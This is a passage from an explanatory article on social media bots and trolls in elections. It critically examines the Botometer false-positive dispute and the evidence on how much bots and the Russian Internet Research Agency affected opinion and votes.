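2. Use the result to estimate how much people would have tweeted if there had been no bots.
3. Compare geographical areas to see how closely each side's share of human tweets matches its share of the vote.
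4. Take the difference between the actual and the bot-free tweets on the day before the election, and convert it into votes using the relationship from step 3.

The first step assumes that bots can affect people within ten minutes but people cannot affect bots that fast. Gorodnichenko and colleagues support this with evidence from the evening when England and Wales played at the 2016 European football championship. People tweeted far less about Brexit during the matches, while bot activity changed little. But a program that retweets every new post with a certain hashtag reacts within seconds, and such programs were free to download. Bessi and Ferrara also saw bot traffic rise after the debates, from between 1,000 and 2,000 tweets an hour to a peak of about 10,000. If a piece of news sets off both bots and people, and the bots are quicker, the model counts tweets that people would have posted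 anyway as an effect of the bots.

The estimate is weakest at step 3, which converts tweets into votes. Places with many Trump supporters produce many pro-Trump tweets and many Trump votes, but this doesn't show that extra tweets produce extra votes. The model's own results make the conversion even harder to accept. According to Mother Jones, each bot tweet led on average to about two new tweets by people on the bot's own side, and a committed supporter who tweets more doesn't cast more votes.

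The result also depends largely on the choice to count only the last day's tweets, and Mother Jones found no evidence in the paper that only those tweets matter. Pro-Clinton tweets had surged in the final five days. Mother Jones read the paper as showing that bots widened Clinton's lead in tweets on the day before the vote, which would mean the 3.23 points went to Clinton. Metro and The National reported that the points went to Trump. A link that Mother Jones had seen blamed Russian bots for costing Clinton three points, although Gorodnichenko and colleagues had not identified who ran the accounts.

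The working paper concluded that the effect was probably marginal but "possibly large enough to affect the outcomes". Its Brexit estimate of 1.76 points does not support this, because Leave won 51.9% of the vote and would still have had a bare majority without those points. A national percentage cannot show whether the effect changed the US result, because Trump lost the popular vote and won the presidency through narrow victories in a few states.

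In the 2021 journal version, Gorodnichenko and colleagues were more cautious. They wrote that their data could not establish causal effects, and the abstract no longer mentions the outcome of either vote. They found that reactions to a tweet mostly ended within two hours, and concluded that bots were unlikely to have a lasting effect even on how much people tweet.

### Why studies of spread seem to disagree

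Other researchers studied whether bots help messages spread, which is easier to measure than their effect on votes. Three prominent studies appear to give different answers.

*The spread of low-credibility content by social bots* (Shao, Ciampaglia and colleagues, 2018) examined links on Twitter to articles from unreliable websites in 2016 and 2017. The researchers found that likely bots were especially active in the first moments after an article appeared, before it went viral, and that people then shared what the bots had posted. Verdict described the tactics they identified, none of which requires a bot that can hold a conversation: hundreds of automated retweets of a single tweet, repeated posts of the same link, and messages aimed at highly influential accounts.

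*The spread of true and false news online* (Vosoughi, Roy and Aral, 2018) compared stories that fact-checkers had rated true with stories they had rated false. The false ones spread faster and reached more people. This difference remained when the researchers used a detector to remove likely bots from the data. Bots had sped up both kinds of story by about the same amount, so people accounted for the difference.

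In *Bots are less central than verified accounts during contentious political events* (2021), González-Bailón and De Domenico studied the 2017 Catalan independence referendum and the yellow-vest protests in France. Verified accounts, which at the time belonged mostly to public figures, journalists and organisations, were far more visible than bots. Bots still attracted more attention than ordinary human accounts.

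A made-up example shows how all three findings can be right. Suppose that without bots, people would share a typical true story 100 times and a typical false one 300 times, and that bots raise both numbers by half, to 150 and 450. The false story is three times as widespread with or without the bots, which fits what Vosoughi and colleagues found. Most of the bots' activity may still have come in the first few minutes after the false story appeared, as Shao and colleagues found. A broadcaster's verified account may also get more retweets than any of the bots, the comparison González-Bailón and De Domenico made.

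Each result therefore supports a narrower claim than people tend to quote it for. Early bot activity does not prove that bots made an article go viral, because their operators may choose articles that were going to do well anyway. The comparison between true and false news does not show whether bots increased the total amount of false news people saw. A ranking of individual accounts by visibility could understate the combined effect of thousands of obscure bots, and the evidence in that study comes from Catalonia and France. *A Decade of Social Bot Detection* notes that scholars have reached no consensus on the impact of bots. They would disagree less if they specified which effect they meant. None of the three studies measured whether anybody changed their mind.

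### Did bots set the agenda in Ohio?

In *Social bots as agenda-builders*, published in January 2026, Arceneaux, Anderson and three colleagues examined whether bots affect which issues campaigns, newspapers and the public talk about, and in what tone. They used about 935,000 tweets from May to November 2022 about Ohio's elections for governor, the Senate and the House of Representatives. The tweets came from 32 campaign accounts, 47 newspaper accounts, members of the public who used election keywords, and 2,064 accounts that a detector called Tweetbotornot had scored at 0.5 or higher.

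To test who influenced whom, the researchers used Granger causality. Bots "Granger-cause" campaign messages about energy, for example, if the bots' earlier tweets about energy improve predictions of the campaigns' later ones beyond what the campaigns' own earlier tweets allow. Despite its name, the method tests only prediction. If a power plant closes, bots may retweet the news within minutes, while a campaign's staff take all afternoon to agree on a statement. The bots' tweets would then help predict the statement without having influenced it.

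Bots predicted tone much better than the choice of issues. In campaign tweets, the effect was about twice as strong for negative sentiment as for positive. Of the 17 issues, bots led the campaigns on four, and the press and the public on one each, which makes six of 51 possible results. If the researchers used the usual 5% threshold and did not correct for the number of tests, two or three would be expected by chance.

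WOSU (2026), a public broadcaster in Ohio, reported that the study concluded that bots could influence what candidates posted about. Arceneaux told the station that the most significant finding was the bots' role in driving negative tone in every combination the team analysed. *Social bots used in political campaigns can amplify messages and influence sentiment*, the researchers' own summary from the University of Florida College of Journalism and Communications, is more restrained and calls the bots' impact "moderate". Influence on the choice of issues also ran more strongly from the public to the bots than the reverse. The public led the bots on eight issues, which suggests that the bots mostly amplified subjects people were already discussing.

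## Botometer and the dispute over false positives

Bessi and Ferrara relied on Botometer to count bots in the 2016 election. Shao and colleagues relied on it to study how stories spread, as did Vosoughi, Roy and Aral. If the program often mistook people for bots, all of these studies attributed some people's activity to bots. The computer scientist Florian Gallwitz and the data journalist Michael Kreil checked 230 accounts that it had flagged and found none that was posing as a person to manipulate opinion. Botometer's developers and several colleagues have replied, and the two sides disagree about both what counts as a bot and how often the program was wrong.

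### How the program scored an account

Researchers at Indiana University released Botometer in May 2014 under the name BotOrNot. Davis, Varol and colleagues (2016) reported that it had already served more than a million requests. By May 2022, a Google Scholar search for either name returned 1,720 results.

The developers began with accounts that somebody had already labelled as bot or human. By 2019 they had 57,155 labelled bots and 30,853 labelled humans. For each account, software calculated more than 1,000 features. *Twitter Spam and False Accounts Prevalence, Detection and Characterization* lists some of them, such as the age of the account, the length of its screen name, whether it still had the default profile picture, and how many verbs and nouns its tweets contained. The developers then used these features to train a random forest, which is a large collection of decision trees. Each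 tree classifies an account as bot or human by applying a series of yes/no tests to its features, such as whether the account is less than a month old.

To score a new account, the program calculated the same features and combined the trees' outputs into a number between 0 and 1, which the website displayed on a scale from 0 to 5. A high score meant that the account resembled the labelled bots.

*Swinging in the States* (2023), a study of disinformation and US elections, warns that the score is not a probability. A score of 0.7 does not mean a 70% chance that the account is a bot. The probability also depends on the base rate, the true share of bots among the accounts examined. Suppose an account has a combination of features that is four times as common among bots as among humans. The chance that it is a bot is 80% if half of all accounts are bots, 41% if 15% are, and 17% if 5% are.

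According to Gallwitz and Kreil (2022), in *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies*, Botometer's ordinary score was based on the assumption that roughly half of the accounts were bots. The third version of the program added a "complete automation probability", which was based on an assumed share of 15%, the top of the range that Varol and colleagues had estimated in 2017 using an earlier version of the program.

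Anyone who wanted to count bots still had to choose a cut-off. On their website, the developers advised against treating everything above "some arbitrary threshold score" as a bot, but many researchers did so. *Public Opinion Manipulation on Social Media*, a study of COVID-19 tweets, calls 0.5 the most common choice. The Pew Research Center used 0.43, and Keller and Klinger used 0.76 in a study of the followers of German political parties. *Red Bots Do It Better* (2019) lowered the cut-off to 0.3, partly because bots were becoming more sophisticated.

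*Spotting political social bots in Twitter* (2020), a study of the Spanish general election of 2019, labelled about 40,000 accounts as social bots because they scored above the 95th percentile of the accounts in the study. This number is not evidence of how many bots there were, because about 5% of any group of accounts score above the group's 95th percentile, even if every account belongs to a person.

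### Why most flags can be wrong

If 500 of 10,000 accounts are bots, a detector that catches 90% of bots and wrongly flags 10% of humans would flag 450 bots and 950 humans. Of the 1,400 flagged accounts, 68% would be human. A researcher who counted the flags would report that 14% of the accounts were bots, nearly three times the true share of 5%.

If 15% of the accounts are bots, the same detector catches 1,350 of the 1,500 bots and flags 850 of the 8,500 humans, so 39% of the flagged accounts are human. The reported share of bots is 22%.

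| True share of bots | Bots caught | Humans flagged | Reported share of bots | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 1,000 | 10% | 100% |
| 5% | 450 | 950 | 14% | 68% |
| 15% | 1,350 | 850 | 22% | 39% |
| 50% | 4,500 | 500 | 50% | 10% |

Developers often test detectors on collections with about as many bots as humans, as in the bottom row, where only one flag in ten is wrong. The top row is more worrying for anyone who studies elections, because the detector would flag 10% of participants as bots even in a discussion with no bots.

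A researcher who knows both error rates can correct for them. With this detector, the reported share is always 10% plus four-fifths of the true share, so a reported 14% means that 5% are bots. But small changes in the error rates can greatly change the result. If the detector wrongly flags 12% of the humans in this discussion, rather than 10%, a reported 14% means that about 2.6% are bots. If it flags 14% of the humans, there may be no bots. Researchers therefore have to measure the error rates on accounts like those in the study, which may be very different from the accounts in a developer's test collection.

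### Tests on politicians, joke bots and old collections

Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020), in *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, tested Botometer on accounts that were mostly known to be either human or bot. They scored 4,134 accounts every day for three months in 2019. These included the accounts of 502 members of the US Congress and 516 members of the German parliament, and 955 bots, most of which openly identified themselves as bots. The other 2,161 accounts came from the collection that Varol and colleagues had labelled by hand, some of which Botometer's developers had used to train it.

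A common measure of a detector is how often it gives a randomly chosen bot a higher score than a randomly chosen human. Guessing would achieve 0.5, and a perfect detector would achieve 1. Botometer's developers had reported 0.94. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser got 0.93 for American politicians and the mostly English-language bots, but only 0.76 for German politicians and German bots, of which they had just 27.

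This rating doesn't account for the base rate, so they also resampled their accounts so that 15% were bots. At Keller and Klinger's cut-off of 0.76, 41% of the flagged accounts were human, and the program missed about 80% of the bots. When all the human accounts belonged to German politicians, 76% of the flagged accounts were human, and the program missed about 90% of the bots.

The 41% is striking because the program wrongly flagged only about 2.5% of the humans, a rate calculated from the published figures. The flags were still unreliable because humans far outnumbered bots and the program caught few of the bots. In a population that was 15% bots, it would have flagged only about 5% of accounts. A strict cut-off can therefore underestimate the number of bots and still produce a list that includes many humans.

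The scores also changed over time. During the three months, 27% of the newly collected bots scored both above and below 0.76 at least once, as did 7% of the German politicians. A study that used a single day's scores might have classified these accounts differently if it had been done a week later.

Botometer's developers objected that some of the German politicians might have automated their accounts to some degree. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser then looked at all 27 politicians whom the program had flagged at the 0.76 cut-off. One had set up her Facebook posts to appear automatically on Twitter, and most of the others had hardly been tweeting. The test has a more serious weakness in its sample of bots, which were conspicuous and often came from a catalogue of creative and amusing bots. The program may miss a quite different share of bots that someone is trying to hide. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser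 did not reject Botometer altogether, but they wanted researchers to check its results by hand. They noted that a version released in 2020 performed better overall.

Other detectors do not settle the dispute, because their results conflict. In 2021, Keller and Klinger, who had earlier used Botometer on the followers of German parties, worked with Martini and Samula to compare three detection methods in five political discussions. They found significant disagreement between the methods, according to *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets* (Hays, Schutzman and colleagues, 2023). When two detectors classify an account differently, either one is wrong or they are detecting different things. Either way, the number of bots a study finds depends partly on which detector the researchers used.

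Hays and colleagues examined the collections of labelled accounts that researchers use to train and test bot detectors, to find out why detectors that do almost perfectly in testing perform so much worse elsewhere. One of the most widely used collections came from Cresci and others in 2017. Checking only whether an account had tweeted the word "earthquake" separated its bots from its humans with 98% accuracy. The human accounts had come from an earlier project on natural disasters, and all of them had used the word. In a collection from 2020, checking only whether Twitter had verified the account gave 82% accuracy, five percentage points below the best published detector. Its creators had automatically labelled verified accounts as human.

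Hays and colleagues then trained classifiers on all the collections but one and tested them on the one left out. They averaged the share of bots and the share of humans classified correctly, so guessing would score 50%. For six of the ten collections, the result was between 52% and 57%. It was above 75% for only three, which shared accounts or collection methods with some of the others.

The researchers built these classifiers themselves, so the results do not measure Botometer's error rate, but they do make its test results less reassuring. *Public Opinion Manipulation on Social Media* cites a rating of 0.99 for the fourth version of Botometer, but a detector can get such a rating by learning patterns in how the accounts were collected.

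### Nearly half of the accounts tweeting about COVID-19

In May 2020, Carnegie Mellon University reported in *Many Twitter Accounts Spreading COVID-19 Falsehoods May Be Bots* that a team led by the computer scientist Kathleen Carley had collected more than 200 million tweets about the coronavirus since January. The university described 82% of the 50 most influential retweeters and 62% of the top 1,000 as bots. An NPR story carried by Michigan Public (2020) had the headline "Researchers: Nearly Half Of Accounts Tweeting About Coronavirus Are Likely Bots".

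About a dozen news outlets reported the research on the basis of the press release, according to Bloomberg's *We Can’t Blame Covid-19 Misinformation on Bots* (2020). Hillary Clinton's tweet about it drew more than 50,000 interactions.

At a seminar in March, Carley had put the claim more carefully. *Bot Twitter Accounts Discussing COVID-19* (2020), a blog post, quotes her as saying that about 45% of users were "more than 50% likely to be bots", meaning that about 45% of the accounts had scored above a cut-off. People then repeated the figure with different meanings. NPR's headline was about accounts, while its article attributed about 45% of the tweets to accounts that behaved like bots. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm involving AI, still carries a summary stating that about half of the tweets appeared to come from bots.

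Nobody outside the team could check any of these versions. NPR noted that Carley had yet to publish the study. The blog post's writer looked for a paper, data, a method or code, and found none. Darius Kazemi, an independent researcher and internet artist, was among those who questioned the claim. Roberts (2020) profiled him for the New York Times in *Who's a Bot?*. Kazemi pointed to an informal audit of a few accounts that the same team had identified as bots in April. Some belonged to people who posted videos of themselves talking.

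Part of the university's statement is hard to interpret even if one trusts the detector. The university attributed 66% of tweets about "reopening America" to accounts that were "possibly humans with bot assistants" and 34% to accounts that were definitely bots. These percentages add up to 100, which leaves no tweets from people posting without the help of software. They may cover only accounts that the team had already flagged, but without the data this is a guess.

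Carley's team had used a detector called Bot-Hunter. *Characterizing COVID-19 Misinformation Communities Using a Novel Twitter Dataset* (2020), a later study from Carnegie Mellon, used it with a cut-off of 0.75 and labelled 14% of 3,629 users as bots. The two studies looked at different users, so the lower figure does not prove that the 45% was wrong. Readers need to know the sample and the cut-off to interpret either figure.

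Twitter's spokesman responded to the research by pointing to an earlier company blog post, *Bot or not* (2020), according to The Hill's *Almost half of accounts sharing coronavirus tweets are likely bots*. The post argues that programs like Botometer learn from people's judgements of public profiles, and that these are a poor guide. An account may have a string of digits in its name because Twitter suggested that name when the user's real name was taken. An account without a photo may belong to a dissident. Somebody who tweets 100 times a day about the Super Bowl may be a keen football fan.

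These are good reasons to expect false positives, but the post does not mention Carnegie Mellon and so does not refute its figure. Yoel Roth, Twitter's head of site integrity, did respond to the study, saying there was little evidence for its dramatic conclusions. Twitter had information about its users that Carley lacked, but it also had a commercial interest in a low bot count. It told NPR that its systems had "challenged" 1.5 million accounts that were targeting discussions of COVID-19, but did not say how many turned out to be automated, so outsiders could not check Twitter's position either.

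### Checking flagged accounts by hand

Gallwitz and Kreil examined the accounts behind published numbers, which the critics of the COVID-19 claim had been unable to do. They had several reasons to expect mistakes. The largest group of "bots" in Botometer's training data consisted of spam and promotional accounts from 2009 and 2010, and the researchers who collected them had not claimed that the accounts were automated. People with little knowledge of automation had apparently labelled many of the other accounts.

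Gallwitz and Kreil had also tested Botometer on well-known people. In April 2018 it gave 47% of the members of Congress on Twitter a score above 0.5. In May 2019 only 0.4% scored that high, and Gallwitz and Kreil suspect that the developers had added the politicians to the training data in the meantime. If so, this might also explain why Botometer did so much better with American than with German politicians in Rauchfleisch and Kaiser's test that spring. In Gallwitz and Kreil's own tests, it still flagged 12% of Nobel laureates and 36% of the staff of the German news agency dpa, and it missed 61% of the bots in the catalogue Botwiki.

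Gallwitz and Kreil also argue that counting bots in this way is circular. To minimise mistakes, a detector has to take the base rate into account, as in the example of the account whose features are four times as common among bots. Choosing a cut-off amounts to assuming a base rate, so researchers who expect many bots can set a low cut-off and find many. This is a sound objection to studies that only count flagged accounts. Gallwitz and Kreil also see little hope that such programs could help estimate the number of bots, which is too pessimistic. Researchers can check samples of flagged and unflagged accounts by hand and use the error rates to correct the count, though few of the studies they criticise had done so.

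Keller and Klinger found that 9.9% of the Twitter followers of seven German parties were social bots during the 2017 election campaign. They did not share their data, so Gallwitz and Kreil repeated the procedure in May 2019 as their main test. Gallwitz and Kreil downloaded the parties' followers, kept the 521,991 that had tweeted at least once, and used the same Botometer cut-off of 0.76. In their sample, 270,572 accounts, or 51.8%, counted as bots.

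They sorted these accounts by score and took every 2,500th, which gave them 109 accounts from the whole range above the cut-off. For each one, they looked for unusual posting times, checked which apps the user had tweeted from, and read the user's tweets and exchanges with other people. They concluded that none of the 109 was a bot.

More than a fifth of the 109 accounts had tweeted only once. Gallwitz and Kreil found that any new account with a single tweet received a Botometer score close to the maximum. One of these users had asked Microsoft for help with her account in 2017 and never received an answer. Many other accounts had been inactive for months or years. Six had tweeted at least once through a game app. Such apps typically reward players for advertising their progress.

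The check leaves little doubt that the 51.8% figure was wrong, but it does not establish Gallwitz and Kreil's "best guess" that there were no bots. If 1% of the flagged accounts had been bots, a sample of 109 would have included none of them about one time in three. If 2.7% had been bots, or about 7,300 accounts, the sample would have included none one time in twenty. Gallwitz and Kreil also did not examine the accounts that Keller and Klinger had flagged in 2017, which may have been different. Still, the jump from 9.9% to 51.8% in 20 months is hard to explain except as a fault in the method.

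Their other sample came from a published study by Dunn and colleagues, who had used Botometer to examine the role of bots in spreading criticism of vaccines and were the only researchers to give Gallwitz and Kreil their list. The list contained 197,971 supposed bots, out of 5.1 million accounts that had tweeted about vaccines. Gallwitz and Kreil took every 1,500th supposed bot, for a total of 132. Eleven of these accounts no longer existed, leaving 121 to examine.

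They classed 116 of the 121 as people or organisations with no signs of automation. Many used their real names, including a paediatrician in California, a public health officer in Uganda and a former director at the World Health Organization. At least two users were on the list because they had retweeted an appeal containing the word "vaccinations", which sought a blood donor for a sick golden retriever. The other five accounts used some automation. One belonged to a hospital doctor, and another retweeted everything with the hashtag #GreenEnergy. None of the five was spreading criticism of vaccines.

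Twitter may have suspended some of the 11 missing accounts for being malicious bots. Even if all 11 were bots, 116 of the 132 flags, or 88%, would still have been wrong. But these errors do not overturn Dunn and colleagues' conclusion that bots played only a limited role.

Gallwitz and Kreil cite two other studies that independently reached similar results. One, by He and colleagues, checked a random sample of 500 accounts that had discussed masks. The other, by Poddar and colleagues, checked the accounts that Botometer had flagged in a study of opinions about vaccines.

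| Accounts | Flagged and checked | Automated, according to the checkers |
|---|---|---|
| Followers of German parties | 109 | 0 |
| Users who tweeted about vaccines, 2017 to 2019 | 121 | 5 |
| Users who discussed masks | 29 | 0 |
| Users with opinions about vaccines during the pandemic | 68 | 1 |

### What the reply answers

Cresci and colleagues responded to Gallwitz and Kreil, and to Hays and colleagues, in *Demystifying Misconceptions in Social Bots Research*, which they revised in July 2025. Two of the six authors, Kai-Cheng Yang and Filippo Menczer, helped develop Botometer.

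Much of the reply concerns definitions. Cresci and colleagues count any partly automated account as a bot and object that Gallwitz and Kreil did not. Gallwitz and Kreil treated news agencies that post headlines automatically and people who cross-post from other apps as human, and they published no rules for labelling. They left suspended accounts out of some analyses and counted them as human in others. Botometer's developers had made a related point in Nieman Lab's *How many bots are on Twitter?* (2022), describing a broad spectrum of behaviour that mixes the characteristics of bots and people.

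The objection is fair, and clear rules and several independent labellers would have made the hand checks more convincing. But it cannot explain most of the errors. Of the 109 flagged followers of German parties, Gallwitz and Kreil mention eight who had posted through a game or another platform. Even if all eight count as bots, 93% of the flags are wrong. One flagged account belonged to a woman who had once asked Microsoft for help, and no reasonable definition would class her as a bot.

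Cresci and colleagues also call it misleading to judge a detector by its results on public figures, since social media teams often run their accounts. This weakens the tests on politicians and Nobel laureates. Gallwitz and Kreil had already written that tests on such accounts cannot show how reliable Botometer is in practice, so they also sampled accounts from real studies. The reply does not refute this more important evidence, because it re-examines none of the 230 accounts, although Gallwitz and Kreil had published both lists of them with a comment on each account.

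In their reply, Cresci and colleagues argue that Hays and colleagues were unfair to compare a general detector with a simple rule made for one collection, especially if the rule uses information that went into the labels, such as whether an account was verified. But Hays and colleagues used their rules to show that simple cues in the collections revealed the labels, and did not recommend the rules as detectors. Cresci and colleagues accept that the comparison can reveal such biases.

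Cresci and colleagues add that the biases are mostly unavoidable. One operator usually creates many bots for the same purpose, so the bots resemble one another, and nobody can draw a random sample of accounts whose operators are trying to hide them. This explains well why bots from one collection differ from those in another, but it does not account for the word "earthquake", which was a peculiarity of the human accounts. Their argument also makes detectors harder to defend, because if no representative collection can exist, nobody can know in advance how often a detector will be wrong about a new group of accounts.

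The reply is most persuasive about the scope of the criticism. Gallwitz and Kreil tested one program and declared that the whole field of social bot research was "fundamentally flawed". Hays and colleagues tested only classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neither critique tested detectors that need no labels and look for groups of accounts that act together, for instance by retweeting the same posts at the same time.

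Gallwitz and Kreil also wrote that they had yet to see one credible example of a malicious social bot. Cresci and colleagues responded by citing studies that led platforms to remove malicious accounts, and others whose findings matched later removals. Because platforms can see information that researchers cannot, these removals show that some of this research found real operations, but not that Botometer's counts were accurate.

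Their argument from government action is weaker, because an official warning shows only that regulators took the research seriously, not that it was right. They mention that the US Securities and Exchange Commission warned investors about social bots in 2014, following earlier studies, for which they cite the 2012 article by Hwang and colleagues about the contest among cat lovers.

Some of the remaining charges concern citation practices. Cresci and colleagues accuse Hays and colleagues of leaving out earlier work that had made similar criticisms, and Gallwitz and Kreil of repeatedly citing their own unpublished talks. Both complaints concern who deserves credit and how much support the critics had. If earlier researchers had already found that detectors fail on unfamiliar accounts, the finding is less original but more credible.

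The two sides differ less in practice than their language suggests. Cresci and colleagues write that bot detection is "nowhere near to being a solved problem" and that no detector can find every type of bot. They recommend trying several cut-offs, checking a sample of the results by hand and publishing the accounts with their scores. Gallwitz and Kreil would ignore any claim about the number or influence of bots that comes without a list of accounts. Such lists have been harder to compile since 2023, when Twitter, now X, ended free access to its data for researchers.

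## The Russian Internet Research Agency and the measured effect on voters

The Internet Research Agency was a company in St Petersburg that ran fake American accounts on Twitter, Facebook and other platforms before and after the 2016 US election. Researchers can identify its Twitter accounts without a bot detector because Twitter published a list of them. Two teams combined this list with repeated surveys of the same Twitter users, and neither found evidence that people whose feeds contained the agency's posts changed their political views.

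### Paid writers and a separate set of bots

The agency's accounts were troll accounts. Joshua Tucker, a political scientist who worked on one of the two studies, stressed in *Examining the Impact of Internet Research Agency Tweets* (Hendrix, 2023) that people in Russia wrote the posts while pretending to be Americans. *Reduced trolling on Russian holidays and daily US Presidential election odds* (Almond, Du and Vogel, 2022) reports that the English-language operation had more than 80 employees in July 2016 and that staff worked 12-hour shifts. The accounts tweeted 35% less on Russian public holidays, which is consistent with staff having those days off.

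Twitter (2018) attributed 3,841 accounts to the agency, though it later reattributed 228 of them to Venezuela. The accounts posted 175,993 tweets in the period Twitter examined, of which 8.4%, or about 15,000, concerned the election. Twitter separately reported 50,258 automated accounts that were linked to Russia and had tweeted about the election, or 0.016% of all accounts on the platform. That was 13 times the number attributed to the agency, but Twitter did not say that the agency ran these automated accounts.

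The archive that Twitter released to researchers in October 2018 contained the agency's 3,841 troll accounts, not the 50,258 automated ones, so research based on it measures the effect of paid writers. The Columbia Journalism Review confused the two sets when it wrote of "Russian bot activity" in its coverage of a study of the troll accounts. Bots could still have helped by sharing the writers' posts. *Suspended accounts align with the Internet Research Agency misinformation campaign* (2023) cites an estimate that 4.9% of liberal users and 6.2% of conservative users in a large collection of election tweets were bots sharing troll content.

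### What 1,496 people could have seen

Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, used a survey that began while the campaign was still secret. The polling firm YouGov questioned 1,496 Twitter users who had agreed to share their Twitter names. It surveyed them several times between April and late October 2016, and asked them after the election how they had voted.

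The researchers listed the accounts each person followed and collected everything those accounts had posted or retweeted in the eight months before the election, 1.2 billion tweets in all. They then searched these tweets for posts from the accounts on Twitter's list. In 2016 a Twitter feed consisted mainly of posts and retweets from the accounts a user followed, so the method gives a good idea of what could have appeared in each person's feed, but it can't show what the person read.

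Sixty-three percent of the respondents could have seen at least one of the agency's posts, usually because an ordinary account they followed had retweeted it. Eady and colleagues applied this percentage to the roughly 51 million Americans on Twitter and estimated that the agency could have reached 32 million people.

That number says little about how much of the material a typical user saw. One percent of the respondents accounted for 70% of the potential exposure, and 10% accounted for 98%. Together with the total number of posts, these percentages imply roughly the following distribution:

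| Respondents | Share of Russian posts | Posts per person over eight months |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1% (15 people) | 70% | 32,000 |
| Next 9% (135 people) | 28% | 1,400 |
| Remaining 90% (1,346 people) | 2% | 10 |

The 15 most exposed people had about 140 Russian posts a day in their feeds. They may have followed so many accounts that they read only a small part of their feeds. Exposure to ordinary political content was also uneven, but much less so. The top 1% of respondents accounted for 24% of exposure to the news media and 37% of exposure to politicians. The agency's accounts differed just as widely in their reach. One percent of them produced 89% of the Russian posts in the respondents' feeds, so most had almost no audience in this group.

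In the last month of the campaign, respondents' feeds contained an average of about four posts a day from the agency, 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. The median for the agency's posts was zero. People who called themselves strong Republicans had about nine times as many agency posts in their feeds as Democrats or independents, so the agency mostly reached people who were already likely to vote for Trump.

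### Opinions and votes

Eady and colleagues compared each person's answers before the campaign with their answers just before the election, and checked whether people with more Russian posts in their feeds had changed more. This method controls for traits that stay the same, such as lifelong party loyalty, but not for changes such as somebody becoming more interested in politics and starting to follow more partisan accounts.

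The survey covered eight issues, including the proposed border wall and tariffs on China, as well as general ideology. Respondents also said where they thought Trump and Clinton stood, and the researchers measured perceived polarisation as the distance between the two positions. Only two of the estimates were statistically significant, about as many as chance would produce, and neither pointed to greater polarisation.

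A result that is not significant can mean that a study was too small. The researchers therefore calculated how large an association they could rule out. For 17 of the 18 outcomes, they could rule out anything above 0.2 standard deviations, a unit based on how much people's answers vary. That limit is loose compared with the effect of advertising. In an experiment that Eady and colleagues cite, issue advertisements shifted opinions by about 0.01 standard deviations, so the agency could have been ten times as persuasive without the study detecting it.

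On voting, the researchers estimated that exposure to the agency's posts changed support for Trump by −0.18 percentage points, with a 90% interval from −1.15 to 0.78. They compare this with Trump's margin of 0.77 points in Wisconsin, but the comparison needs two adjustments. Each voter who switches from Clinton to Trump changes the margin by two votes, so a shift of 0.78 points would change it by about 1.6 points. However, the estimate applies only to Twitter users, about 21% of adults. If the posts affected nobody else, even the top of the interval would change the margin among all voters by about 0.3 points, less than half of what Clinton needed in Wisconsin. This calculation is rough because the effect in one state could differ from the national average, but it makes it unlikely that the agency's tweets decided the election by persuading the people who saw them.

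The study is less informative about how persuasive the posts were. Most of the heavily exposed respondents were strong Republicans, and anyone who already preferred Trump in April 2016 could not switch to him. Eady and colleagues acknowledge that the result might have been different if the posts had reached other people. The agency had also been tweeting at Americans since about 2014, so the first survey would already reflect any opinions it had changed before April 2016.

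The measure of exposure is another weakness. It counted the posts in people's feeds, and Tucker described it as a ceiling because people may have seen far fewer. If many of the people counted as exposed saw none of the posts, including them would dilute any real effect and make it harder to detect. Tucker replied that exposure was so concentrated that the measure probably still separated people who saw many of the posts from people who saw none.

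### A smaller test in 2017

In *Assessing the Russian Internet Research Agency’s impact on the political attitudes*, Bail, Guay and colleagues (2019) had reached a similar conclusion about a different period. They used October and November 2017 surveys of 1,239 Republicans and Democrats who visited Twitter at least three times a week. Twitter gave them the identities of 4,256 agency accounts, including ones it had withheld from the public.

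The researchers counted someone as having interacted with the agency if the person had liked or retweeted one of its posts, followed one of its accounts, or followed somebody who mentioned one. By this definition, 19% of the respondents had interacted with the agency. On average, these interactions made up only 0.1% of their likes, mentions and retweets. People who mainly followed political accounts from their own side were the most likely to interact with the agency.

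The main analysis compared 44 people who first interacted with the agency between the two surveys with 1,106 who had never done so. Bail and colleagues looked at six outcomes:

- how warmly people felt about the other party
- whether they would mind having its supporters as relatives, friends or colleagues
- where they placed themselves between liberal and conservative
- their views on ten policy statements
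- how many political accounts they followed
- what share of those accounts belonged to their own side

None of the six outcomes changed significantly. But one group had only 44 people, so a simple comparison would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if it were at least about 0.4 standard deviations, which would be very large for a few tweets. A second analysis covered February 2016 to April 2018 and included 213 people who had interacted with the agency, 67 of them at least three times. It could have detected smaller effects and found none, but it measured only one outcome, how respondents described their own ideology.

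The study also missed exposure through friends' retweets, which was probably the main route, because Twitter had deleted retweets of the agency's posts along with the posts themselves. Bail and colleagues considered this a minor gap because mentions were far more common than retweets in their data. According to Eady and colleagues, however, retweets accounted for 75% to 80% of exposure by election day in 2016. If the same was true a year later, many of the 1,106 people in the comparison group had seen the agency's posts too. Twitter had also suspended many of the accounts in early 2017, which reduced the number active on a typical day from about 300 to 100.

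Both surveys depended on people willing to answer questions repeatedly and let researchers examine their Twitter accounts. Such people may be more trusting or more interested in politics than others. The 2017 survey also left out independents, who might have been easier to persuade.

### Evidence that points the other way

*Analyzing Twitter Users' Behavior Before and After Contact* (2020) reports that people behaved significantly differently on Twitter after the agency's accounts had contacted them, including in how often they tweeted. But the agency may have picked people who were already becoming more active, and the paper was not intended to establish cause and effect.

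Almond and colleagues used Russian holidays as a natural experiment. These holidays have no obvious connection with American politics, except that fewer trolls are at work. In betting markets on the 2016 election, the Democrats' odds were best on these days, as one would expect if trolling hurt them. The method is clever because it does not require data on who saw which post, and it could pick up effects that spread through the news. But the markets opened in November 2014 and the analysis uses seven holidays a year, so it covers only about 14 holidays before the vote, and a few unrelated news stories could have produced the pattern. The odds also reflect what gamblers expected on a given day, not how people voted.

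### Effects that a survey of individuals would miss

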